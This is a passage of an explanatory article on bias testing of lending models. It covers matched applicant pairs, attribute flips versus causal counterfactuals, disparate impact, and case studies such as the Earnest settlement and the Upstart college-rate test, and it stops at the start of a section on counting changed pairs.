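# Testing lending models for bias with matched applicants, and choosing a remedy

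## How lending models decide, and what a bias test looks for

A lending model is software that scores, approves, refuses or prices applications for credit. Some lending models are scorecards that add up points for a few facts about the applicant. Others use machine learning and more than a thousand inputs, and researchers have begun testing large language models, the software behind chatbots, as loan officers. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, age or receipt of public assistance. For home loans, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 adds disability and the presence of children in the household. Such characteristics are called protected attributes.

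A bias test checks lending decisions for differences associated with a protected attribute. The tester can submit matched pairs, which are two versions of one application that differ only in the attribute or in something that signals it, such as a name. The tester can also compare outcomes across groups of real applicants. If either method finds a gap, the lender must identify where in the process it arose before choosing a remedy.

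### One application, from form to interest rate

In 2016, a graduate could ask the student-loan company Earnest to refinance her loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that closed a state investigation of Earnest, describes how the company processed such an application. The settlement is based on allegations that Earnest denies. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) dates it to July 10, 2025.

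Her application went through three stages. First, a prescreen applied knockout rules, which are fixed conditions that end an application immediately. One rule refused anyone without at least a green card, before any check of ability to repay. Next came a "quick score" with more knockout rules, and then a risk score. The refinancing model was a scorecard. Staff picked the variables and weights that they expected to predict default, and the total determined both the recommendation to approve or refuse and the interest rate, with higher totals getting better rates. A human underwriter could then overrule the recommendation.

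Newer models are trained instead of using hand-picked weights. Developers collect old loans, label each as repaid or defaulted, and fit a function that turns an applicant's inputs into a probability of default. The predictions are rough. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) obtained every input that a large American online platform used to underwrite about 80,000 personal loans, and trained their own model on them. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, their model ranked the defaulter as riskier about two times in three, compared with one in two for random guessing.

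The platform turned risk into price by way of the cumulative loss rate, the share of the principal that the lender expects never to get back:

cumulative loss rate = (1/P₀) × Σₜ f(t) × (Pₜ − Rₜ)

Here P₀ is the sum lent, f(t) is the probability of default in period t, Pₜ is the principal outstanding then, and Rₜ is the amount the lender expects to recover. Suppose a $10,000 loan can default in only one period, with a probability of 5%, when the borrower owes $6,000 and the lender expects to recover $1,000. The cumulative loss rate is then 0.05 × 5,000 / 10,000, or 2.5%. A curve assigns a target return to each loss rate, higher for riskier loans, and the lender sets the interest rate to achieve that return.

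Approval also requires a cut-off, and denial rates can rise sharply there. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, an analysis of more than 30 million home-purchase mortgage applications between 2018 and 2024, found that denial rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points where an applicant's debt payments reach 50% of income.

### Where a group difference gets in

Bias can enter a lending model through its labels, because a model trained to copy earlier decisions also copies any bias in them. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that Earnest designed its later model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its refinancing decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could override the refinancing model on both approval and price. Earnest had no written policy for these exceptions and no practice of recording them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount that her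 score did not support, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. Overrides like these can create a gap in outcomes, and a model trained on the results can reproduce that gap years after the overrides stop.

Repayment is a better label than a past decision, but a lender observes defaults only on the loans it made, so its records don't show which applicants it wrongly refused. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) addressed this by checking whether rejected mortgage applicants later fell behind on other debts, such as car loans.

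Blattner and Nelson mainly studied missing credit history. People with few past loans have thin files, and a score computed from a thin file is a noisier measure of risk. A lender who knows this gives the score less weight and relies more on the average for similar applicants. In the simplest version, with bell-shaped distributions, the weight on the score is V/(V + N), where V is the variance of true risk and N is the variance of the noise. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority mortgage applicants as for others, which makes N 4.8 times as large. If V and N are equal for other applicants, and V is the same for both groups, the weight is one half for other applicants and about 0.17 for minority applicants. A good record then moves the lender's estimate only a third as far for a minority applicant. They estimate that making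 scores equally precise for both groups would shrink the disparity in approval rates by about half.

Lacking a credit file is a less common problem than people used to think. A widely quoted estimate put the number of American adults without a credit record at 26 million in 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) cut that to 13.5 million, and estimated 7.0 million (2.7% of adults) for 2020, when another 9.8% had a record too old or too sparse to score. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit files to census and tax records and found that about 91% of people have a file by age 30, with little difference by race. The contents of those files differ much more. By that age, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of White Americans have a payment at least 90 days late on their report, most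 often a phone or utility bill in collection. Average scores in 2020 were 621 for Black Americans and 719 for White Americans. The median Black score falls below the minimum for a conventional mortgage, while the median White score counts as prime.

A lending model that isn't given an applicant's race or sex can still pick up information about them through proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected attribute. A postcode is a proxy for race in a segregated city. Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard included the cohort default rate, the average rate of loan default associated with the applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.

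How strong must the link be? Courts and agencies have not clearly settled it. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first report of a law firm that served as independent monitor of the online lending platform Upstart, gives the common understanding: a close proxy is a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it correlates with a protected attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that such a definition depends on what the model happens to predict. Correlation also misses local giveaways. A field that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for a few people inside it may correlate only weakly with membership, yet a flexible model can single those few out. Sharma, who works at Upstart, would flag an input if the group's share reaches a threshold T anywhere in its range:

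T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

In this formula, π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is how many times more likely a value must be among members than among non-members to be flagged. With B at 19, a value is flagged when 95% of the applicants who have it belong to the group, if the group makes up half of all applicants. For a group that makes up 3%, the threshold is 37%. Using 95% for every group would require a B of about 614 for the small group, and most proxies for small minorities would go unflagged. The lender still has to choose B. The test also checks inputs one at a time, so it can miss several innocuous fields that together reveal a person's group. Practitioners also agree to accept some proxies, such as credit scores, even though they plainly differ between groups.

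### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law divides these cases into two categories. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected attribute or a close proxy for it. It doesn't require hostility, so a rule that explicitly separates people by race counts even if the lender adopted it with good intentions. A business reason may not justify such a rule.

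Disparate impact concerns neutral rules with unequal results. Relman Colfax set out the analysis in three steps:

1. Does the rule or model disadvantage a protected group disproportionately?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. If it does, would a workable alternative meet the same need with a smaller gap?

A rule that fails step 2 is unlawful under this doctrine, and so is one that passes step 2 while the lender ignores a good alternative at step 3. The college default rate shows how the steps work. The unequal penalties belong to step 1. A lender would answer at step 2 that colleges with many defaulters tend to produce more of them. Step 3 then asks whether the applicant's own income and payment record would predict as well without the college. (The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has since removed disparate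 impact from its credit regulation, though Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, point out that courts have consistently found it in the statute itself.)

For a fully automated model, testers usually measure the step 1 gap without adjusting for credit score, income or anything else, even though applicants differ in risk. Relman Colfax defends this approach, arguing that adjusting for a credit score assumes the score is justified and has no better substitute, which steps 2 and 3 are meant to test. Adjusting makes more sense where staff exercise discretion, because the tester then wants to know whether they treated similar applicants alike.

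### Two questions that sound alike

Testers usually check whether an applicant would have been treated differently as a member of another group by using an attribute flip. They change the protected attribute or a proxy for it, leave every other field the same, and run the application again. The difference in outcomes across many such pairs is called the paired gap. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) identifies the method's weakness, which is that postcode, occupation and education stay the same even though they correlate with race and sex in the real population. A flip therefore measures the response to one field and does not reconstruct the application the same person would have filed had they lived as a member of another group.

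Measuring whether groups fare differently requires real applicants. The result is a group gap, which can be large even if the model responds to no protected attribute. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats definitions based on group gaps and definitions based on the model's response to a protected attribute as separate families. Definitions within the group family can also conflict with each other. A model is calibrated for a group if the default rates it predicts match the actual ones. When default rates differ between groups, a model cannot, except in special cases, be calibrated for each group and also have equal error rates across them.

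The lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied did not use race or sex as inputs, so changing either would not change its output, and the paired gap is zero by construction. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers used one they had rebuilt from the same inputs. That score still underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Actual prices showed the same pattern. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men, so women were paying somewhat too much for their risk.

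Adding race and sex to the rebuilt model corrected the miscalibration and barely changed its ability to rank borrowers. It would also have lowered approvals by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised them by 1.5 points for women. But changing only an applicant's race or sex would then alter some decisions, and the lender would be committing disparate treatment. No version of the model available on this platform avoided both the miscalibration and the disparate treatment.

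Readers who expect a biased model to overstate Black borrowers' risk may be surprised that the error here is to understate it. This fits what Bakker and colleagues found in credit scores. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of White individuals fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years. They note that Blattner and Nelson saw no such pattern among mortgage applicants, so it may not hold for every kind of credit. A group can also get prices that are low for its actual risk and still be approved less often. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, report that race-blind automated underwriting systems approve minority applicants less often, mainly because their credit scores are lower and their debts are larger relative to what they own or earn.

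The tester must also choose which outcome to compare. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models on mortgage applications, found that a model could look relatively fair in its decisions and still give applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods more reasons for denial.

### Who runs the tests, and when

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test for bias. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending unit. Lenders typically rank models by risk and review their inputs, sometimes using green, yellow and red lists of variables. They then run a full disparate-impact analysis on models that approve or price loans, usually after developers have tuned the models for accuracy and before launch. Outside mortgages, lenders rarely know an applicant's race, so testers estimate it from surname and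 address.

Many lenders separate the people who build a model from the people who test it, because they fear that giving builders race data would itself count as disparate treatment. One engineer described colleagues who learned that their model had failed and had to change it, but could not see the analysis that would have shown them how. Another lender lets developers query an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because enough runs would amount to using the demographic data indirectly. Not all firms test their models for bias. A lawyer at one firm saw little value in testing models built on ordinary credit data, partly because the firm was not sure what it would change.

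Outsiders also test lending models for bias. Interviewees described examinations by federal regulators as a stronger incentive than private lawsuits. Upstart accepted its monitor under an agreement with two advocacy groups, and state attorneys general and academics run their own inquiries. Outsiders can test matched pairs with little more than a working application form, but they need records of real applicants to measure a gap between groups.

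Both models and the people who apply can change after launch. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and the settlement requires the company to test its models and knockout rules every year. It also provides for extra tests after events such as a new or updated model, a credible complaint from staff or a change in regulatory guidance.

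### Three places for a remedy

A lender that finds a gap can change the data, the training or the outputs. Changing the data before training, called pre-processing, can mean dropping an input, as Earnest agreed to do with the college default rate and school rank, or limiting what an input reveals. Sharma's example is length of credit history, which helps to predict repayment but can reveal age; capping it may hide the age and keep some of its ability to predict repayment.

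Changing the training means refitting the model with different settings or a different objective. Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about remove one input at a time, retrain, and see whether the gap narrows, which is partly a change to the data and partly a change to the training. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best. Post-processing changes the trained model's scores, cut-offs or decisions without changing the model itself.

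Knockout rules and human overrides lie outside the model, so they need separate fixes. Thin files are harder to fix. When Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, or gave minority borrowers more weight in training, the difference in accuracy between groups hardly changed, because the credit reports lacked the necessary information.

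## Theory: what it means to change an applicant's race or sex

A causal counterfactual is the application that a person would have filed as a member of another group. Unlike an attribute flip, it also changes whatever the person's race or sex has already affected, such as their pay. Whether a test finds bias can depend on which of the two it uses.

### One applicant, two answers

Write A for the applicant's group, X for the other fields on the form and f(A, X) for the model's score. For an applicant from group a with fields x, the flip measures

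flip effect = f(a′, x) − f(a, x)

where a′ is the other group. The causal counterfactual also needs an account of how the fields came about. Suppose X = h(A, U), where U is everything about the applicant that group membership does not affect, and u is this applicant's value of it. Then

causal effect = f(a′, h(a′, u)) − f(a, x)

In a hypothetical society, employers pay members of group B $10,000 less than others for equal work. Income in thousands of dollars is 50 + u, less 10 for group B. The lender's score is 600 + 2 × income, and the cut-off is 710. An applicant from group B earns 50, so she scores 700 and the lender refuses her. Changing only her group leaves her income at 50 and her score at 700.

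Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compute the causal version in three steps, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer u from the known facts. Since 50 = 50 + u − 10, her u is 10.
2. Action: set her group to the other value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on group. Her income becomes 60 and her score 720, and the lender approves her.

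They call a model counterfactually fair if its prediction Ŷ has the same distribution in both worlds, for every applicant and every possible prediction y:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means "with group set to this value". The conditions after the bar are the same on both sides because both sides describe the same real person. The definition compares probabilities because a tester often can't recover u exactly. It applies to each person separately because a model could strongly favour half of the applicants, penalise the rest, and still have an average effect of zero.

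Kusner and colleagues hold constant only the things that group membership does not cause. Paraphrases of their definition often blur how it differs from a flip. For example, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a world in which only the protected attribute has changed, which sounds like a flip.

The lender's score in the example is not counterfactually fair. A score of 600 + 2 × (income + 10 for group B) is counterfactually fair, and it gives the applicant 720. But this score uses her group, so flipping her group while leaving her income at 50 now lowers her score to 700. No score that rises with income can pass both tests here, because a score must ignore group to pass the flip test, and a score that ignores group drops when discrimination cuts someone's pay. The new score also awards points for group membership, which is disparate treatment on its face.

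Leaving group out of a model can itself create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose customers of one race prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. A linear regression on car colour alone overcharges them, while a regression on both colour and race does not. The income example works the same way if u alone determines who repays. If half of all applicants belong to group B and u has a variance of 100, a regression on income alone marks down members of group B by the equivalent of $8,000 of income, compared with equally reliable people outside it. When group is included, the regression adds back the missing $10,000 without a separate adjustment.

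### If the lower income does raise the risk

Pay usually affects repayment. Someone earning $50,000 has less left for instalments than someone earning $60,000, whatever the reason for the difference. Suppose 10% of borrowers default at the lower income and 8% at the higher one, and each default costs the lender $5,000. The expected loss is then $500 on a loan to our applicant and $400 on a loan to her counterfactual self. A score that treats her as earning $60,000 understates the expected loss on her loan by $100.

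Counterfactual fairness requires the lender to use such a score anyway. If group membership affects default, even a perfect prediction of default fails the definition. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a prejudiced employer who rejects a qualified person, leaving that person without a wage to repay a loan. They concede that the result may seem unfair to banks, but argue that fairer lending could increase the number of successful businesses owned by women and gradually weaken prejudice. They don't estimate either effect.

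The researchers measured how much accuracy was lost by making predictions counterfactually fair, using records of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. A model that predicted first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance scores had a typical error of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised the error to 0.894, and two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. When the researchers simulated students from their assumed causal model, the predictions made without race and sex as inputs still changed when a student's race changed. They barely changed with sex, because sex had little effect on grades and scores in the data.

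The causal counterfactual shows that the applicant earning $50,000 bears the cost of her employer's discrimination, but it doesn't show that the lender should bear it instead. Approving her at 720 moves $100 of cost to the lender or its other customers, and she still has a one-in-ten chance of default. The lender could first look for a remedy that doesn't depend on her group. A smaller loan might lower her risk to 8%, and a record of paying rent on time might predict repayment better than income does. If income still predicts default after that, the lender has a reasonable case for using it. The equations don't determine who should bear the remaining cost, which is a question about justice.

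### Allowing some routes and forbidding others

Path-specific fairness lets the tester accept some effects of group membership and forbid others. The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to the competitive ones. Kusner and colleagues accept an effect of sex on rejection that runs through choice of department because, they argue, applicants control that choice. They would forbid a direct effect of sex on rejection.

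*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) sets out the general procedure. The tester draws a diagram of causes, chooses which routes to forbid, and works through the diagram from group to decision. The tester uses the changed group along forbidden routes and the applicant's actual group along the others. The model passes if the average decision stays the same among applicants who share a chosen set of facts. If the tester forbids every route and those facts are all the applicant's other fields, this is counterfactual fairness. If the tester forbids only the direct arrow from group to decision, every other field keeps its actual value, and the procedure reduces to an attribute flip.

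Suppose that $6,000 of the pay gap comes from unequal pay for the same job, and $4,000 from choices of occupation that the tester is willing to accept. The applicant's result then depends on which routes the tester forbids:

| Forbidden routes | Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use of group (the flip) | 50 | 700 | Refuse |
| Direct use and unequal pay | 56 | 712 | Approve |
| All routes | 60 | 720 | Approve |

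If unequal pay accounted for only $4,000, the middle row would give an income of 54, a score of 708 and a refusal. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits causal definitions with making such value judgements explicit. That is fair, but the tester still needs a defensible estimate of the split, which a lender's records won't usually contain. People may also choose an occupation because employers in better-paid ones discouraged them, which makes it doubtful that the choice should count as an acceptable route.

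A field like income mixes the effect of discrimination with useful information about the applicant. Nabi and Shpitser proposed averaging over such fields, which discards both. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) instead recovers the applicant's own contribution, u, and rebuilds the field without the unfair part. In the example, that means adding 6 to the applicant's income.

### A model that never sees race

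If a model doesn't take group as an input, as on the platform that Coots and colleagues studied, then f(a, x) and f(a′, x) both equal f(x), and the flip effect is zero. The test shows only that group isn't an input, which the tester could have learned from the list of inputs. The lender's original score in the income example doesn't take group as an input either, yet group has a causal effect of 20 points on it.

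A tester can instead split the other fields into a proxy p and the rest r, flip the proxy, and measure f(p′, r) − f(p, r). The result can differ a lot from the effect of group. Suppose a model subtracts 15 points for certain postcodes, where 80% of group B and 20% of everyone else live. Flipping the postcode changes a score by 15 points, but the average difference between the groups due to postcode is only 15 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 9 points, because some of group B live outside those postcodes and some of everyone else live in them.

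A gap from flipping a proxy doesn't prove bias, because a proxy can carry information about risk as well as race. Income is a proxy for group in our example, and nobody would call the score biased merely because it rises with income. A zero gap is also little evidence about the rest of the model, because the college or postcode may affect the score even if the name on the application doesn't.

### Is race something a tester can change?

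All of this treats group membership as a switch. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that race is not one. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. She accepts that experimenters can get round the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, but objects that they reduce race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. On the constructivist view, which she says most academics and judges claim to hold, slavery, segregation and immigration law gave those signs their meaning. She extends the argument to credit.

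*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the objection to causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that a tester can alter one arrow and leave the others unchanged. The paper compares sex with Catholicism. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so it would be odd to list them as its effects. A modular diagram would imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means. Likewise, the paper argues, the pattern of men applying for mathematics and women for other subjects is part of what sex means in society. If sex were only a bodily trait, like attached earlobes, rejecting people because of it might be irrational or unkind, but it would not be the special wrong we call discrimination.

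The income example treats lower pay as an effect of belonging to group B. If lower pay is instead part of what it is to belong to group B, then removing it changes the category, and it is no longer clear who the person earning $60,000 is supposed to be. Path-specific methods have the same problem because they still switch race at the top of the diagram, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out.

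Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply a similar argument to a mortgage. A lender's software refuses Nora, who earns $40,000. It is easy to understand the claim that she would have got the loan with an income of $60,000. But to judge the claim that she would have got it if she were not Latina, someone has to decide what being Latina consists of and which facts about Nora stay the same. Different decisions can make the claim true or false. Kasirzadeh and Smart want developers to write down these decisions and justify them before running any test.

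Even a tester who accepts the switch must choose among many sets of equations that fit the same data, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can fully settle which set is right. Suppose u varies symmetrically around zero, and replace group B's income rule, 40 + u, with 40 − u. Both rules produce the same distribution of incomes in group B. But our applicant's u is now −10, so her counterfactual income is 40 and her score is 680 instead of 720. This rule is far-fetched, since the qualities that raise pay in one group would lower it in the other. Milder versions, in which employers reward some qualities less in group B, are much harder to dismiss. For a lender, choosing the equations seems a more immediate obstacle than the dispute over what race is.

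### Changing what the lender perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself, so they don't have to imagine another life for the applicant. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, a short blog post, treats the experiment as starting when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The applicant's schooling and pay are settled by then, so it makes sense to hold them fixed. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, similarly break race into elements and propose measuring the effect of exposure to a racial cue.

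The best-known studies of discrimination work this way. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that people don't perceive race separately from the rest of a file. They cite evidence that Black-sounding names also prompt beliefs about social class and criminal records. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two people, one Black and one White, were both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The location is surprising only for the White person, so matching the files on location has made them differ in another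 way. The tester therefore has to make a moral judgement about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend that judgement. They don't reject such experiments or most of the conclusions people draw from them.

Greiner and Rubin's approach suits software better than people in one respect, because a tester can run both versions of a file and see both outcomes. A researcher can't erase a loan officer's memory and show her the same file under another name. The software's inputs are also on record, so the tester knows exactly what the model received. In a simple scorecard, an income of $50,000 earns the same points whoever has it, and a signal such as a name can't change how the other fields are scored. A large language model processes the name together with everything else, and may weigh a job title or an address differently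 depending on the name. The 2024 objection then applies in full, although the tester can investigate by changing the name on many different files and checking whether the gap in outcomes depends on what else is in them.

The approach works poorly for a model that receives no signal of race, because there is no perception to change. People earlier in the process, such as the underwriters whose decisions the model learned to copy, may still have perceived race. Testing the model's response to a racial signal would not detect any effect of their perceptions.

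Mossé and colleagues treat race as a cause, but not one that can be changed on its own. They model it as an abstraction of more specific features, as red is an abstraction of crimson and scarlet. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one because it is crimson, and also because it is red. The researcher must state which features make up race, and changing race then means changing some of them. In the income example, a tester who counts only the signal on the form leaves the applicant's income at 50, and one who includes the pay penalty raises it to 60. Both have changed her group, but under different assumptions, and Mossé and colleagues agree that choosing between those assumptions takes a moral judgement.

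Their framework also suggests a check testers can run on software. An abstraction works well if nearly all the specific features it covers have about the same effect on the outcome. If several signals of the same racial group each lower a score by about 20 points, the tester can reasonably describe this as the model's response to race. If only the name lowers the score, the tester should report a response to names.

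## Building matched applications and measuring the paired gap

In the oldest form of matched-pair testing, an investigator trains two people, one Black and one White, gives them equivalent finances, sends them separately to the same lender and compares how the staff treat them. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Department of Justice tested small-business lending this way. According to the CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets*, testers made 100 visits to 50 bank branches in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Nassau County, New York. The CFPB gave the Black testers slightly stronger finances than their White partners, so weaker finances could not explain worse treatment.

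Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment of Black and White Small Business* (2024) reports that lenders showed interest in an application from 40% of the White testers and 23% of the Black testers. Staff also steered Black testers more often towards substitutes such as business credit cards. A test of lending software would miss both problems, because people discouraged at the branch may never apply.

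Tests with human testers don't always find a clear gap. *All Other Things Being Equal* (Turner, Freiberg and colleagues, 2002) reported on tests of mortgage lenders in Los Angeles and Chicago for the US housing department. In Los Angeles, Black and Hispanic testers fared worse on some points, but the overall pattern did not differ statistically from equal treatment (Turner, Godfrey and Ross, *Other Things Being Equal*). In Chicago, large lenders treated minority testers better than small lenders did.

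James Heckman raised a well-known objection to such audits in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998). Investigators can match testers only on the traits they think of, but the lender's staff also respond to other traits, such as confidence or fluency. Even if these other traits are equally good on average in both groups, a difference in their spread can create a gap. Suppose a branch encourages anyone whose file and impression add up to at least 100 points. Impressions average zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10 among White testers and 5 among Black testers. If every file scores 90, the branch encourages 16% of the White testers and 2% of the Black testers. If every file scores 110, the figures are 84% and 98%. The branch applies the same rule to everyone, but the gap favors White testers when the investigator writes weaker files and Black testers when the files are stronger.

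Testing a lending model avoids most of this problem, because the model receives only the fields on the application and the tester sets all of them. The problem can return when the application leaves out something important. *Hidden in the Reasons* gave language models mortgage applications that contained no credit information. One model still cited credit history as a reason for denial, and did so more often when the neighbourhood was mostly minority.

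### Building the pairs

The tester begins with a set of base applications. Real ones are usually better than invented ones, because their incomes, debts and loan sizes occur in realistic combinations. *Hidden in the Reasons* built 8,373 pairs from records of American mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Using refused applications let the researchers compare the models' reasons with the lenders', but the gap they measured may not hold for approved applicants. Every base application also came from a minority neighbourhood, so the version with a White neighbourhood was always the edited one. If the editing itself changed a model's output, that change would look like a racial gap. Drawing half the base applications from each kind of neighbourhood would guard against this.

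Base applications also need enough borderline cases. Suppose the cut-off is 700 and a Black-sounding name lowers the score by 5 points. Only applications that score from 700 to 704 under the White-sounding name will change from approval to refusal. If 2% of applicants fall in that range, 1,000 pairs drawn at random will produce about 20 changed decisions, and 1,000 pairs drawn from applicants above 750 will produce none. Testers should compare scores if they have access to them. If they get only decisions, they can add extra borderline applications, then weight the results so that these cases count in proportion to their share of real applicants.

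The tester next chooses how to signal race. Stating it explicitly makes clear what changed, but few lenders outside the mortgage market collect race, and a language model may respond differently to an explicit racial label than to an ordinary file. A name is more natural, but it can also suggest social class. To separate the two effects, the tester can use several names for each racial group and vary their class associations. If scores differ by 8 points between two White-sounding names of different class, but by 3 points between a Black-sounding and a White-sounding name of the same class, class affects the score more than race does.

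Places and colleges carry even more information besides race. *Hidden in the Reasons* signalled race by changing two fields together, the neighbourhood's minority share and its income relative to the metropolitan area. The researchers kept the income change small by choosing a White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with relative income within 10% of the original. Even so, the design can't show how much each field contributed. Four versions of each application would separate them: the original, one with only the minority share changed, one with only the neighbourhood's income changed, and one with both changed. Close matching also left about 53% of the eligible applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in Texas without an acceptable White match, so the results may not represent them.

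The tester must then decide whether to hold the remaining fields fixed, as in an attribute flip, or to adjust them, as in a causal counterfactual. Holding them fixed can produce an applicant unlike almost any real one, such as someone buying a house in a cheap rural postcode at a Manhattan price. A model trained on real applications has had few or no examples like this, so its output may be erratic. To guard against this, the tester can drop any edited application that has no close counterpart among real ones, or adjust the house price along with the postcode and report the result as the effect of both.

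The tester should send both versions to the same release of the model at about the same time, in random order. A conventional scorecard returns the same answer every time, so one run is enough, but a language model may pick its words partly at random. *Hidden in the Reasons* turned this randomness off, which makes the results repeatable but may not match how a lender would run the model. With the randomness on, if a model approves a borderline application half the time, two runs of that same application will disagree in half of all cases, even without bias. The tester therefore needs to run each version many times and compare approval rates.

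A useful check is to run placebo pairs, which differ in something that should carry no racial information, such as two White-sounding names with similar associations. If 8% of decisions change in the placebo pairs and 9% in the real ones, most of the changes in the real pairs are probably due to the model's sensitivity to small edits.

### A test of three colleges

An advocacy group tested the lending platform Upstart through its public rate-quote tool and published the results in February 2020. Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) describes the hypothetical applicant as a 24-year-old analyst in New York City who earned $50,000, had $5,000 in savings and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. Only the college was supposed to change. The group published these quotes for a five-year loan:

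| College | Annual rate | Origination fee | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,287 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

About 89% of Howard's students were Black, and 59% of New Mexico State's were Hispanic. The Howard graduate would pay about $3,500 more than the New York University graduate. The real gap is somewhat larger, because the fee comes out of the $30,000, which would leave the Howard graduate $729 less to put towards the old loans. Over three years, the difference in total payments was only $583.

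Upstart objected to the method. In *Upstart's Commitment to Fair Lending*, its co-founder Gu wrote that one person had requested 26 quotes over two and a half months, that his credit report had changed during that time, and that the group had then selected the three results that best suited its hypothesis. Upstart also told Bloomberg that its underwriting model had changed materially over the same period (*Lender Disputes Accusations of Discrimination Based on College*).

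These are serious faults if Upstart's account is right. A changed credit report adds a second difference to every pair, and a changed model adds a third. Publishing only three of 26 quotes also makes it hard to tell whether they show a pattern or just reflect which quotes were chosen, although the Student Borrower Protection Center wrote that its findings were consistent across the other applicants. The group could have largely answered the objection by requesting the New York University quote at the beginning, middle and end of the test and publishing all 26 results. If that quote had stayed near 16%, changes in the credit report or model during the test could not explain a rate of 21% for Howard.

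Gu also argued that Upstart's model approved 46% more graduates of schools such as Howard than a traditional model would, at annual rates 18% lower. That may be true, but the advocacy group had compared two graduates under Upstart's model alone. A model can treat Howard graduates better than a traditional model would and still charge them more than otherwise identical graduates of New York University.

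The best evidence that the college mattered came from Upstart. Gu had said that the model used groups of schools instead of individual ones. The U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a review several senators requested, found that Upstart sorted colleges into eight groups by the average entrance-test score of their incoming students. It added that Upstart did not dispute, in writing or in talks with Senate staff, that a Howard graduate would pay more than a New York University graduate. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), who worked for the advocacy group, recreated the college groups from public data and found that Howard was the only historically Black college in the top half.

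The size of the effect is uncertain. New Mexico State is less selective than Howard, yet its graduate got a lower rate. Either the test-score groups did not affect rates in a simple way, or something else changed between the two quotes. Upstart stopped grouping colleges by test scores before its independent monitor, Relman Colfax, began work, and the monitor took no position on the matched-applicant test.

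The same study compared Wells Fargo's loans for four-year and community colleges and reported a $1,134 penalty on a $10,000 loan. This was hardly a matched-pair test, because the group averaged the advertised range of rates for each of two products, one repaid over 15 years and the other over 12, and no lender made a decision about either applicant.

### Counting the pairs that change

With enough pairs, the tester can ask whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a lending model decides 1,000 applications, each once under a Black-sounding name and once under a White-sounding name:
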